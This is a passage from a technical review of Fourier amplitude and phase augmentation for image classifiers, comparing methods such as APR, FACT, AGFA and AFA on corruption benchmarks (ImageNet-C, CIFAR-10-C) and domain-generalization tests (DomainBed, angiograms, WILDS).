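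RAS⁴DG also did well when trained on a single hospital. With training on hospital 2, ordinary training averaged 52.1% on the other four hospitals, RAS⁴DG 72.1% and PhaseAT 74.3%. This was PhaseAT's largest gain over ordinary training, and RAS⁴DG achieved about nine tenths of it with random amplitudes. In four of the five single-hospital experiments, PhaseAT led RAS⁴DG by 2.21 to 2.26 points, which is surprisingly uniform for averages with standard deviations above one point.

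The results weaken the idea that phase is the stable part of an image. If phase recorded shape reliably and stayed the same across hospitals, a network should have gained nothing from learning to tolerate errors in it, yet even random shifts added 4 points. One explanation is that texture also depends on phase. Small shifts at high frequencies rearrange the fine grain of tissue but leave larger structures recognisable, so PhaseAT may be randomising a kind of texture that amplitude methods can't change. Sharshar and colleagues instead attribute the gain to greater attention to anatomy, but they have no test that separates the two explanations.

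The tolerance has limits. Without the mask, when all frequencies could move by the full step, accuracy fell 21 points below ordinary training. Phase seems to hold the content approximately, which justifies keeping it roughly intact but not treating its exact values as the object's identity.

### What keeps the label valid

The methods rely on different safeguards for the label.

| Method | Effect on phase | What limits the change | Main risk to the label |
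|---|---|---|---|
| AGFA | None before clipping | Averaging with the original amplitudes | Strong generated waves cover the object |
| Adversarial amplitude swap | None before clipping | Pixel limit on the original attack | Very small at 8/255 |
| AAUA | Reverses waves whose amplitude turns negative | Variation within the batch, five steps | Large shifts distort broad shapes |
| AAD | None for the waves that remain | Random thresholds | Waves that define the class disappear |
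| D-GAP | Mixes in the target's phase | Blending weights | The target's object becomes visible |
| FAA | Changes it in the chosen rings | Number of rings, reconstruction loss | Small details change |
| PhaseAT | Changes it directly | Largest angle, mask | Structures move or dissolve |

AGFA depends most on the conjecture that phase carries the content, because its generated amplitudes need not resemble those of any real image. Mixing the original amplitudes back in added 2 points on PACS, which suggests that phase alone did not keep the labels reliable. The adversarial amplitude swap depends little on the conjecture, because a change of at most 8/255 per pixel would preserve the label whether it affected amplitude or phase.

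FAA has the only safeguard that tests each image for lost content. The test isn't conclusive, because a reconstruction network trained on thousands of street images can fill in a plausible road sign that the remaining rings no longer contain. The loss is also averaged over the whole image, so a few wrong pixels on a distant pedestrian barely increase it.

PhaseAT's limit on angles lets longer waves move further. A shift of 57° moves a wave with a period of 8 pixels by 1.3 pixels, but one with a period of 100 pixels by 16. Classification can tolerate this because moving a tumour slightly within an image doesn't change the image's label. Sharshar and colleagues plan to extend the method to dense prediction, which includes segmentation. In segmentation, the structures in the image would move while the label map stayed fixed, so some pixels would have the wrong label.

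## Measured effects on corrupted images

Researchers use common image corruptions to test whether training on altered amplitudes protects a network from damage absent from its training images. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, cite an earlier result in which the error rate rose from 22% on ordinary ImageNet test images to 64% on ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of them.

The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C differ greatly in how they affect phase. If amplitude augmentation works by making a network rely on phase, it should help most with corruptions that preserve phase and least with those that change it. Results for each corruption type therefore test this explanation better than the average does.

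### What each corruption does to the spectrum

If no pixels clip, changing the brightness affects only the zero frequency and changing the contrast scales all the other amplitudes, so neither changes the phases. Fog also lowers the contrast, but it adds a cloudy layer with its own phases. Snow and frost add new structure too.

A Gaussian blur also keeps the phases, but other blurs do not. An out-of-focus lens spreads each point into a disc. The Fourier transform of a disc is negative in some rings of frequencies, which flips the phase there by 180 degrees. For a disc 10 pixels across in a 224-pixel image, the first such ring runs from about 27 to 50 cycles per image. Waves in that ring keep at most 13% of their amplitude, so the flips have little effect on the image. Motion blur also flips the phase at some frequencies. Zoom blur averages the image with enlarged copies of itself, which displaces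 details more the farther they are from the centre.

Elastic distortion and glass blur move pixels locally, which shifts the phases of short waves more than those of long ones. Pixelation and JPEG compression simplify the image in small blocks, which changes the amplitudes and phases of fine detail. ImageNet-C is distributed as compressed files, so even its contrast images have slightly altered phases. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues avoid the compression in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) by applying the corruptions in memory.

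### How far noise shifts the phases

Gaussian noise has the same average strength at every frequency. A photograph's amplitudes fall roughly as 1/f, so noise overwhelms the highest frequencies first. We can estimate where this starts for a grey image of N × N pixels, with N = 224, pixel values from 0 to 1 and a standard deviation of σ = 0.25. By Parseval's theorem, the squared amplitudes of its nonzero frequencies add up to N⁴σ². If each amplitude is a/f, this total also equals a² times the sum of 1/f² over the grid, or about 33a², so a ≈ N²σ/√33.

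Noise with a standard deviation of s has a typical amplitude of N·s. It equals the image's amplitude at

f = Nσ / (s√33) ≈ 9.75/s cycles per image.

For faint grain (s = 0.08), the noise exceeds the signal above 122 cycles. The highest horizontal or vertical frequency is 112 cycles, so only some diagonal waves, about 12% of the coefficients, are above this threshold. For heavy noise (s = 0.38), the threshold is 26 cycles, and about 96% of the coefficients are above it.

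Under the same model, if a wave is r times as strong as the noise, the chance that its phase shifts by more than 45 degrees is 1 − Φ(r)², where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Over the whole grid, about 16% of phases shift this much with faint noise and nearly 60% with heavy noise, compared with 75% if the phases were completely random.

These estimates contradict part of Chen and colleagues' explanation for amplitude-phase recombination (APR), that common perturbations change high-frequency amplitudes significantly but have little influence on phase. They support this with a two-dimensional plot in which the high-frequency amplitudes of noisy CIFAR-10 images separate from those of clean ones, but they show no such plot for phase. The energy of weak noise, like that of a small attack, goes about equally into amplitude and phase. This agrees with the ImageNet example from Lee and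 colleagues, in which most phases changed. That example uses only one image, but it averages over all the corruption types.

The claim holds better for the waves that make up most of a picture. Even with heavy noise, the 4% of coefficients below the crossover hold about 70% of the image's contrast energy, and at 10 cycles the phase typically shifts by only 16 degrees. Chen and colleagues are also right that changing the amplitude alone can mislead a network. In Yin and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training recognised 44.5% of low-contrast images and 44.9% of images with Gaussian noise.

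### Scores on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C

Chen and colleagues tested four convolutional networks on small corrupted images. The table gives the average error rate in percent. APR-P takes the amplitude from another training image, APR-S takes it from a second altered view of the same image, and APR-SP uses both.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.0 | 55.6 |
| Mixup | 23.5 | 52.6 |
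| APR-P | 19.7 | 46.6 |
| AugMix | 12.5 | 38.3 |
| APR-S | 12.2 | 36.8 |
| APR-SP | 10.0 | 33.9 |

APR-P tests the amplitude swap most directly because it adds nothing else to ordinary training. It removed about a third of the errors on CIFAR-10-C, much less than AugMix did. APR-SP also lowered the error on clean CIFAR-10 images, from 5.4% to 4.7%.

APR-S's lead over AugMix is too small to mean much. Chen and colleagues evidently copied their scores for AugMix and ordinary training from Hendrycks and colleagues' AugMix paper, since the numbers are identical. Hendrycks and colleagues had trained two of the four networks for 100 epochs, while Chen and colleagues trained all four for 200, with a different learning-rate schedule.

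Swapping amplitudes between images can reduce accuracy on clean images when there are many classes. In tests by Yucel and colleagues, APR-P lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images from 70.9% to 63.7%, while APR-S raised it to 77.0%. The 70.9% baseline is rather low, since Lee and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 78.3%, but APR-P also lowered the average across Yucel and colleagues' five networks, from 72.9% to 70.3%.

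### ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time

On ImageNet-C, a network's corruption error is the sum of its errors over the five severities of a corruption, divided by the same sum for AlexNet and expressed as a percentage. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruption types. The table gives Chen and colleagues' results with a ResNet-50, where lower is better.

| Corruption | Effect on phase | Ordinary | AugMix | APR-P | APR-S | APR-SP |
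|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Scrambles weak waves | 79 | 65 | 64 | 61 | 55 |
| Shot noise | Scrambles weak waves | 80 | 66 | 68 | 64 | 61 |
| Impulse noise | Scrambles weak waves | 82 | 67 | 68 | 60 | 54 |
| Defocus blur | Flips some weak waves | 82 | 70 | 70 | 73 | 68 |
| Glass blur | Moves fine detail | 90 | 80 | 89 | 87 | 84 |
| Motion blur | Flips some weak waves | 84 | 66 | 69 | 72 | 68 |
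| Zoom blur | Moves detail | 80 | 66 | 81 | 81 | 80 |
| Snow | Adds structure | 86 | 75 | 69 | 72 | 62 |
| Frost | Adds structure | 81 | 72 | 69 | 67 | 62 |
| Fog | Adds broad structure | 75 | 67 | 55 | 62 | 49 |
| Brightness | None before clipping | 65 | 58 | 57 | 56 | 53 |
| Contrast | None | 79 | 58 | 58 | 70 | 57 |
| Elastic distortion | Moves structure | 91 | 79 | 85 | 83 | 83 |
| Pixelation | Changes fine detail | 77 | 69 | 66 | 79 | 70 |
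| JPEG compression | Changes fine detail | 80 | 69 | 72 | 71 | 69 |
| **Mean (mCE)** | | **80.6** | **68.4** | **69.3** | **70.5** | **65.0** |

APR-SP raised the error on clean images only from 23.9% to 24.4%. Adding APR-SP to DeepAugment, which distorts training images with a second network, lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) from 63.1 to 57.5, with almost no change in clean error.

Some of the differences between corruption types fit the spectral account. APR-SP reduced the contrast score by 22 points, and APR-P alone reduced it by almost as much, probably because a swapped image takes on its donor's contrast. Scores for the three corruptions that mainly displace structure (glass blur, zoom blur and elastic distortion) improved by only 6, 0 and 8 points. Training with fixed phases gives a network no practice with displaced structure. Brightness improved by only 12 points, but this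 doesn't count against the account because there was little to recover. Yin and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 lost only about 6.5 percentage points of accuracy when the brightness changed.

The account doesn't predict the large gains on noise (24 points on average), snow (24) or frost (19), which all change phase considerably. One possible explanation is that training on random amplitudes makes the network rely less on weak high-frequency waves and more on broad structure, whose phases noise changes less. But defocus blur also leaves broad structure intact, and the gain there was only 14 points. AugMix also improved the contrast result by 21 points, so that gain isn't specific to amplitude swapping.

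AugMix was better than APR-SP on five of the 15 corruption types, by as much as 14 points on zoom blur. It makes three chains of randomly chosen operations, averages their outputs, and averages the result with the original image. None of the operations is a blur, but an average of shifted and rotated copies looks somewhat like a zoom or motion blur, which may be why AugMix helps on those blurs.

### How much of APR-S comes from AugMix's operations

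Chen and colleagues didn't test the AugMix operations in APR-S without the amplitude swap. Yucel and colleagues came close to doing so with the single-image version of HybridAugment, which applies nearly the same operations but exchanges fine detail instead of amplitude spectra. On the same four networks, it reduced the CIFAR-10-C error from 29.0% to 14.6%, which is about 86% of the improvement that APR-S achieved.

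The operations therefore probably account for most of the gain from APR-S on CIFAR-10-C. But the exchange of fine detail may have contributed to the 14.6%, and results for similar operations elsewhere vary widely. AutoAugment applies a learned selection of them in sequence. Hendrycks and colleagues tested it without the operations that overlap with the test corruptions and got an error of 26.0%, barely better than ordinary training. Yin and colleagues removed only the brightness and contrast operations, used a larger network, and got an error of about 14%, compared with 23% for ordinary training.

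On ImageNet-C, APR-S had an mCE of 70.5, compared with 68.4 for AugMix. AugMix also trains with a consistency loss between the original image and two altered copies, which requires extra passes through the network. APR-S does not use this loss.

### Trade-offs between low and high frequencies

Training a model to handle one corruption often makes it less accurate on another. Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images with added Gaussian noise. Its accuracy rose from 44.9% to 69.6% on images with Gaussian noise, but fell from 57.2% to 47.4% on foggy images and from 44.5% to 35.8% on low-contrast ones.

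Yin and colleagues explain this by frequency. Noise is strong at high frequencies compared with a natural image, so a network trained with noise learns to ignore those frequencies and depend more on low ones, where fog and contrast changes have most of their energy. They also tested networks on CIFAR-10 images with single waves added. Networks trained with noise handled high-frequency waves much better than an ordinary network did, but handled the lowest-frequency waves slightly worse.

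APR-SP mostly avoids this trade-off, improving results on noise, fog and contrast by more than 20 points each. This is probably because an amplitude swap multiplies low and high frequencies by factors of similar size, whereas white noise mainly affects high frequencies. Yin and colleagues recommend varied augmentations for the same purpose, and in their tests AutoAugment also improved results on all three corruptions.

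Yin and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with random noise whose average strength at each frequency matched that of fog. Accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The noise and the fog had different phases and so looked different, which shows that training on one corruption may not help with another even when their amplitude statistics match. Yin and colleagues add that a network can more easily learn to ignore high frequencies than low ones, because most of the energy in natural images is at low frequencies.

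*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) uses a training penalty to control which frequencies affect a network's output. Networks sensitive mainly to low frequencies were the most robust to blur, while those sensitive to a broad range of frequencies were more robust to weather and digital corruptions.

### HybridAugment++ and Fourier-basis augmentation

HybridAugment++, which adds an exchange of fine detail to APR, scored slightly better than APR-SP in Yucel and colleagues' tests. Its average error over five networks was 8.9% on CIFAR-10-C and 31.5% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 9.8% and 33.4% for APR-SP. On ImageNet-C its mCE was 67.3, compared with 68.9 for APR-SP.

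A version with a stronger blur shows the frequency trade-off. It reduced the mCE to 65.8, improving by 7 points on defocus blur and 10 on glass blur. But it was 5 points worse on both fog and contrast, and its error on clean images rose from 23.7% to 25.5%.

Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap*, don't swap amplitudes at all. Their method, auxiliary Fourier-basis augmentation (AFA), adds one wave of random frequency, direction and strength to each colour channel:

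x̂ = clip( x + strength · wave ).

The added wave changes both the amplitude and the phase at its frequency. For the 224-pixel image in the noise calculation, an added wave with a strength of 10, which is within the tested range, is about 36 times as strong as the image's own wave at 50 cycles. It therefore almost completely replaces the phase at that frequency. Before clipping, the phases at other frequencies stay the same.

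The network trains on the ordinary image and the AFA image together. In networks that use batch normalization, which rescales features by their average and spread, AFA keeps separate statistics for the two kinds of image. AFA reduced a ResNet-18's mCE on ImageNet-C from 84.7 to 81.0 with the separate statistics and an additional loss term, but only to 84.4 without them.

With a ResNet-50, AFA reduced the mCE from 76.7 to 68.0 and raised clean accuracy from 75.6% to 76.5%. In the same table, APR-SP had an mCE of 72.7, and combining the two methods gave 66.7. On CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-18, AFA had an error of 11.8%, compared with the 17.0% that Yucel and colleagues report for APR-P. Frequency augmentation can thus improve robustness without using another image's amplitudes or preserving every phase.

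Published ImageNet-C scores for APR-SP vary more between papers than most methods differ from each other. Chen and colleagues report an mCE of 65.0, Yucel and colleagues 68.9 and Vaish and colleagues 72.7, all with a ResNet-50. APR-SP lowered mCE by 15.6, 11.7 and 4.0 points compared with the ordinary network in each paper. The network in Vaish and colleagues' table also had a clean error of 28.1%, almost four points higher than in the other two papers, so its training may have gone less well. Yucel and colleagues used released weights for competing methods where they could, which may explain their figure. Their fog score is still low, at 51, but their Gaussian noise score is 62 instead of 55 and their impulse noise score is 64 instead of 54. The large gain on fog therefore seems more reliable than the full gain on noise.

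By 2023, APR-SP also performed worse than more varied augmentations on larger images. In Lee and colleagues' tests on the corrupted version of ImageNet-100, PRIME, which randomly combines changes to colour, geometry and frequency content, had an mCE of 60.9, compared with 65.4 for APR-SP. APR-SP did better on CIFAR-10-C, with an error of 8.7% compared with 10.1% for PRIME. The two approaches seem to complement each other, as combining PRIME with VIPAug, Lee and colleagues' extension of APR-SP, gave an mCE of 55.4. However, accuracy on clean images fell to 79.8%, two points below ordinary training.

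### Transformers and large pretrained models

Nearly all these results come from convolutional networks, but Yucel and colleagues also trained Swin-Tiny, a small transformer, on ImageNet. HybridAugment++ reduced its mCE from 59.5 to 54.8 and its clean accuracy from 81.2% to 80.6%. All 15 corruption scores improved. The fog score improved by only 1 point, compared with 17 for the ResNet-50, while the three noise scores improved by 6 to 11. Even without HybridAugment++, Swin-Tiny was more robust than the ResNet-50 with APR-SP. Since HybridAugment++ also exchanges fine detail, this test doesn't isolate the amplitude swap's contribution.

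AFA also reduced the mCE of a compact convolutional transformer from 70.7 to 61.0 and the CIFAR-10-C error of ViT-Lite, a small vision transformer, from 24.0% to 13.3%. AFA adds waves to images, so these results provide little evidence about swapping or mixing amplitudes.

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 study robustness to corruptions but do not measure the separate effect of amplitude augmentation on a transformer or a large pretrained model. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) lists HybridAugment++ and AFA among methods that extend mixing to the frequency domain. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) tests a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and compares against methods including AugMix, Mixup and DeepAugment, but not an amplitude swap. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites evidence that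 a model pretrained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned can be substantially more robust than one trained from scratch. Amplitude augmentation might therefore improve the robustness of such a model less, but this needs to be tested directly.

Large-scale pretraining hasn't made models robust to image corruption. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 25.7% on ImageNet-C for CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. Adapting the model during testing raised this only to 26.3%. CLIP recognised 55.0% of the images with changed brightness but only 17.6% of those with reduced contrast, although neither corruption changes the phases much.

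## Measured effects on unseen domains

Corruption tests degrade images without changing their medium, so they don't measure whether amplitude augmentation helps with a new style, camera or place. Xu and colleagues reported large gains on unseen domains of this kind, including 3.5 points on PACS from amplitude mix alone. But papers on domain generalization often use their own data splits, networks and tuning, which can affect results as much as the method does. The DomainBed test suite is meant to remove these differences.

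### DomainBed's rules

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on seven datasets under shared rules. Each domain of a dataset was held out in turn, as is standard. A random 80% of each domain's images were used for training or for the final test, and the other 20% only for choosing hyperparameters. The whole study was run three times with new splits, hyperparameters and initial weights, so the reported standard errors include variation from the hyperparameter search.

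Each method gets 20 random combinations of settings for each unseen domain. All datasets except two sets of handwritten digits use a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and the same ordinary augmentation: random crops, flips and colour changes, plus a 10% chance of turning the image grey.

The rules also cover how to choose among trained networks without target data. Training-domain validation picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-out source images. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation holds out each source domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the held-out domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also report an "oracle" choice that uses target labels, limited to 20 queries and without early stopping, but they don't consider it a valid way to benchmark.

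Amplitude mix is sensitive to the choice of validation method because the best mixing strength η depends on the target domain. Training-domain validation measures accuracy on familiar styles, where amplitude is a fairly reliable cue, so it may favour a weaker mix than would work best on an unfamiliar style. Leave-one-domain-out validation at least tests each setting on a style the network hasn't seen.

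Ordinary training on the pooled source images, which this literature calls empirical risk minimization (ERM), scored 85.7 on PACS, where the best published method had scored 84.5, and 67.5 on OfficeHome, where the best had scored 65.5. Part of the reason ERM did better is that most earlier work on PACS used a smaller network, ResNet-18.

### Amplitude mixing on five datasets

In 2023, Kim and colleagues compared AGFA, their method for generating difficult amplitudes, with FACT and amplitude mix on five DomainBed datasets. These were PACS, OfficeHome, VLCS (photographs from four older collections), TerraIncognita (animals photographed by automatic cameras at four locations) and DomainNet (a large set with six styles, from photographs to quick doodles). The table gives a ResNet-50's average accuracy on the unseen domains, with and without SWAD's weight averaging.

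| Training | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| Amplitude mix | 84.7 | 75.9 | 64.0 | 46.8 | 42.0 | 62.7 |
| FACT | 86.4 | 76.6 | 66.6 | 45.4 | 42.6 | 63.5 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| SWAD with amplitude mix | 88.1 | 78.2 | 70.3 | 51.2 | 46.4 | 66.8 |
| SWAD with FACT | 88.1 | 77.7 | 70.6 | 51.0 | 46.7 | 66.8 |
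| AGFA | 89.3 | 79.5 | 71.5 | 52.4 | 47.1 | 68.0 |

Without weight averaging, amplitude mix is 1.5 points worse than ERM on average and FACT is 0.7 points worse. Both beat ERM only on PACS. Only one of the 14 other methods in the same comparison has a higher average than ERM, and FACT does better than 11 of them. With weight averaging (SWAD), adding amplitude mix or FACT changes the average by no more than 0.1 points.

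Kim and colleagues were proposing a competing method, so they had an interest in the outcome. They copied the scores for ERM and SWAD from an earlier paper and ran only FACT, amplitude mix and AGFA themselves. If their training setup generally gave lower scores than the earlier paper's, amplitude mixing would look worse against ERM and SWAD than it is.

The AGFA paper's own ablation sets the weight of the adversarial loss to zero, which leaves something close to plain SWAD. This scored 88.1 on PACS and 70.6 on OfficeHome, the same as the copied SWAD figures, so the finding that mixing adds nothing to SWAD on these two datasets is fairly secure.

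The comparison with plain ERM has no such check, and on PACS it depends on which ERM score is used. Amplitude mix scores 0.5 points above the copied ERM score of 84.2, but 1.0 below the 85.7 that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained. Differences this small are hard to settle, partly because DomainBed's results are difficult to reproduce. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that the released code and seeds search different settings from those behind the published scores. On OfficeHome, the two ERM scores are almost identical (67.5 and 67.6), so amplitude mix's loss of 3.6 points there is more reliable.

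AGFA includes SWAD, so its fair baseline is 66.9 rather than 64.2, and its lead is 1.1 points, which may still be slightly optimistic. Kim and colleagues varied two settings on PACS and OfficeHome, the weight of the adversarial loss and the largest share of generated amplitude. In all four sweeps, the value AGFA uses also gave the highest accuracy on the hidden domains. They write that they chose settings on validation data, as DomainBed requires, but validation on the source domains would have to predict accuracy on the hidden domains very well to select the best value every time.

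### Why the first reported gains were larger

The published and rerun scores for FACT disagree in different ways on the two datasets that both papers cover.

| Source of scores | PACS baseline | PACS, FACT | OfficeHome baseline | OfficeHome, FACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2021 | 84.1 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 66.6 |
| Comparison of 2023 | 84.2 | 86.4 | 67.6 | 66.6 |

FACT's overall OfficeHome score is the same in both papers, and its scores on the four domains each differ by less than a point. The papers disagree only because the baseline is 2.9 points higher in the later comparison, which turns a gain of 1.8 points into a loss of 1.0. Network size may explain the higher baseline. Wang and colleagues' D-GAP paper lists Xu and colleagues' OfficeHome scores as ResNet-18 results, although the original table doesn't name the network. If that is right, FACT needed the larger ResNet-50 to match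 its earlier score.

On PACS, both papers used a ResNet-50 and their baselines agree almost exactly, but FACT scores 1.8 points lower in the rerun. The largest drop is on sketches, from 84.5 to 81.2. Kim and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to slightly different data splits. Xu and colleagues used the split that came with PACS and tested on every image of the unseen domain, whereas DomainBed sets aside a random 20%. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because a harder split should have lowered the baseline too.

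Training length is another possible explanation. Xu and colleagues trained FACT for 50 epochs with batches of 16, roughly 20,000 steps on PACS. Kim and colleagues trained AGFA for at most 5,000 steps. FACT's teacher is an average of the student's weights over about 2,000 steps, so early in training it still consists largely of the starting weights, including an untrained final layer. If FACT also ran for only 5,000 steps, it trained with a poor teacher for much of that time.

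Tuning probably contributed as well. Xu and colleagues set η separately for each dataset, using 1.0 for FACT on PACS and 0.2 on OfficeHome. Kim and colleagues describe how they searched for AGFA's settings but not which η they used for FACT or amplitude mix. If they used 1.0 on OfficeHome, the test would be unfair.

Both papers used random crops, flips and colour changes, so ordinary augmentation is unlikely to explain much of the difference between their results. The colour changes already vary brightness and contrast, which leaves less for an amplitude change to add in both papers.

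The gain from amplitude mix without the consistency loss shrank most in the rerun, from 3.5 points to 0.5. Xu and colleagues measured this gain only with a ResNet-18, and the larger network in the rerun may already have learned some of what it would learn from mixing. But in their tests FACT gained about as much with a ResNet-50 as with a ResNet-18, so network size can't be the only cause. Amplitude mix originally helped mainly on art and sketches, but in the rerun it lost 1.0 point on art and gained 1.5 on sketches and 3.9 on cartoons.

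Other methods' scores have also dropped in reruns. RSC, a feature-suppressing method, has a published ResNet-50 score of 87.8 on PACS, but Xu and colleagues got 85.2 from its code, which is also its DomainBed score. Wang and colleagues also reran FACT and got slightly lower numbers than the published ones, though they printed the published ones in their tables. FACT's lower score in the rerun is therefore probably not just due to a competitor's carelessness.

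### Photographs, drawings and camera locations

An average over five datasets mixes very different kinds of shift, so the next table groups the hidden domains in Kim and colleagues' results by type. It gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding amplitude mix or FACT. It omits DomainNet's infographics, which fit none of the groups.

| Hidden domain | Amplitude mix, against ERM | FACT, against ERM | Amplitude mix, against SWAD | FACT, against SWAD |
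|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, in datasets that also contain art or drawings (4 domains) | −3.8 | −2.4 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Cartoons, clip art, sketches, doodles (6) | +0.5 | +1.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Paintings and other art (3) | −3.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Another collection of photographs, VLCS (4) | −1.4 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| Another camera location, TerraIncognita (4) | −1.0 | −2.4 | +1.2 | +1.0 |

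The clearest pattern is the loss on photographs, which appears in all 16 comparisons behind the first row, with and without SWAD. The networks are pretrained on ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, so the amplitude cues they have already learned remain useful when the hidden domain is photographic. Mixing makes them rely less on those cues. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that networks trained on phase-only art or cartoons did worse on photographs. AGFA is an exception, scoring 0.1 to 0.9 points above SWAD on the same four domains.

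Drawings benefit mostly in the smaller datasets. FACT adds 3.4 points on PACS cartoons, 4.6 on PACS sketches and 3.3 on OfficeHome clip art. On DomainNet's clip art, sketches and doodles, the change is between −1.0 and zero. This may be because the network still trains on clip art and doodles when DomainNet's sketches are held out, so it has already seen many line drawings. DomainNet also has 345 classes, compared with seven in PACS, and a network may rely more on amplitude to distinguish that many. The results here don't separate these two explanations.

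Amplitude mixing is poorly suited to domains that differ in viewpoint or composition. Xu and colleagues say OfficeHome's domains differ in both style and viewpoint, and a chair seen from above has different phases from one seen from the side. The VLCS collections are all photographs, so much of the difference between them is in which objects people chose to photograph and how they framed them, which amplitude mixing can't imitate. With SWAD, both methods lose about two points or more on SUN09 and VOC2007, two of the VLCS collections.

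Results on the four camera locations in TerraIncognita differ with and without SWAD, a weight-averaging method. With SWAD, both methods improve accuracy at every location, by 0.2 to 1.9 points. Without it, FACT loses 7.5 points at one location and up to 1.9 at the others. ERM's score at the location with the 7.5-point loss already has a standard error of 2.5 points, so weight averaging may just be making noisy results more stable. Changing the amplitude can imitate different light or a different camera, but it preserves the outlines of the trees and rocks behind the animal, so a network can still learn to associate a species with a place.

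DomainBed also includes a shift, in Colored MNIST, where changing amplitudes barely helps. A digit's colour predicts its label in the training domains, but the relation is reversed in one hidden domain. ERM scores 10.0% on that domain and AGFA 10.5%, while guessing between the two labels would give 50%. Each digit occupies one of two colour channels and leaves the other empty. The misleading colour remains because a new amplitude spectrum can brighten the empty channel but can't draw the digit there, since the digit's phases exist only in the channel it occupies.

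AGFA's sweeps support Xu and colleagues' view that the strength of the mix should match the size of the shift. On PACS, accuracy rises steadily with the maximum share of generated amplitude, from 88.0 at zero to 89.3 at one. On OfficeHome, it peaks at 71.5 with a maximum share of 0.2 and falls to 70.7 at one. The best values, 1 for PACS and 0.2 for OfficeHome, also worked best for η in FACT, although AGFA's amplitudes come from a generator instead of other training images.

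Gains on PACS are also much larger when the network trains on one domain and is tested on the other three. With a ResNet-18, AGFA scores 64.6%, compared with 46.6% for ERM and 54.4% for EFDMix, which matches the distributions of internal features between images. Training on sketches alone gives the largest gain, from 27.5% to 58.3%. Kim and colleagues took the competing scores from another paper, and AGFA's weight averaging may account for part of the lead. But in He and colleagues' comparison, FACT also gained 13 points over ordinary training when trained on a single domain, far more than when trained on three. Single-domain gains are probably larger because a network trained on only one style has more to learn from artificial ones.

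### X-ray images from other hospitals

Amplitude mixing doesn't always help networks trained on a single domain, though. *AngioDG* (Atwany, Lashgari and colleagues, 2025) tests amplitude mix on the task of outlining the heart's arteries in X-ray angiograms, where a dye makes them visible. All networks train on 173 images from one hospital in Shanghai and are tested on five other datasets, including images from Spain, Mexico and another Chinese hospital.

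AngioDG measures how much each channel in the network's first layer helps the segmentation, then strengthens the useful channels and weakens the others. It doesn't alter the images. The competing methods use the same network, a U-Net with a ResNet-50 backbone, and the same training settings. MixStyle mixes the means and standard deviations of internal features between images, and TriD replaces these statistics with random values. The table gives Dice scores in percent. OxAMI is a set of 56 images from the researchers' local hospital.

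| Training | Home hospital | OxAMI | Other four datasets | All five unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added method | 83.3 | 78.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| Amplitude mix | 84.2 | 75.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 |
| MixStyle | 83.9 | 78.7 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| TriD | 84.2 | 76.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| EFDMix | 84.0 | 79.0 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| AngioDG | 83.9 | 79.4 | 74.8 | 75.7 |

Amplitude mix is meant to improve performance on unseen datasets, but it lowers the average score on them by 0.3 points while raising the score at the home hospital by 0.9. Nearly all of the drop is on OxAMI, where the spread between images grows from 7.8 to 14.5 points, evidently because the method fails badly on some of them. On the other four datasets, the score rises by 0.5 points on average, mostly because of the 30 Spanish images. A second measure, of whether the outlined vessels stay connected, falls from 80.6 to 79.6 on the unseen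 datasets.

Like Kim and colleagues, Atwany and colleagues were promoting their own method, which beat the untreated network by only 0.7 points. The differences between the methods are too small to rank them with confidence. But an amplitude mix that worked on sketches brought no general benefit in this test. Angiograms are grey, so they have no colour cast to vary, and their thin vessels depend on fine detail, which a mix over the whole spectrum can disturb. The donor images also all come from the same hospital, so the mixed amplitudes stay within a narrow range.

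Segmentation across scanners is one of the tasks where gains recur, but the gains seem to depend heavily on training with amplitudes from more than one scanner. The published gains on retinal images came from Fourier domain adaptation, which uses images from the target hospital, and from FedDG, which mixes in amplitudes from several other hospitals.

### Field data and other kinds of pretraining

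WILDS is a collection of datasets with distribution shifts that arose naturally, for example because researchers put cameras in new places. Wang and colleagues include FACT as a baseline on two of these datasets, using networks pretrained on unlabeled images with SwAV, a self-supervised method. They train a linear classifier on the frozen features before fine-tuning the whole network, which makes early training more stable.

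On iWildCam, whose training images come from 243 wildlife cameras, FACT raised macro F1 on new cameras by 3.5 points over training without augmentation. This gain is larger and clearer than the one on TerraIncognita, which has only three training cameras and so offers far fewer spectra to mix, but the two experiments also use different measures and pretraining. FACT also gained five points on bird calls, where the images are spectrograms.

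On Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task, no general-purpose augmentation, including FACT, gained more than 0.8 points. Self-supervised pretraining had left little room for improvement, except for methods such as D-GAP that also use images from the target hospital.

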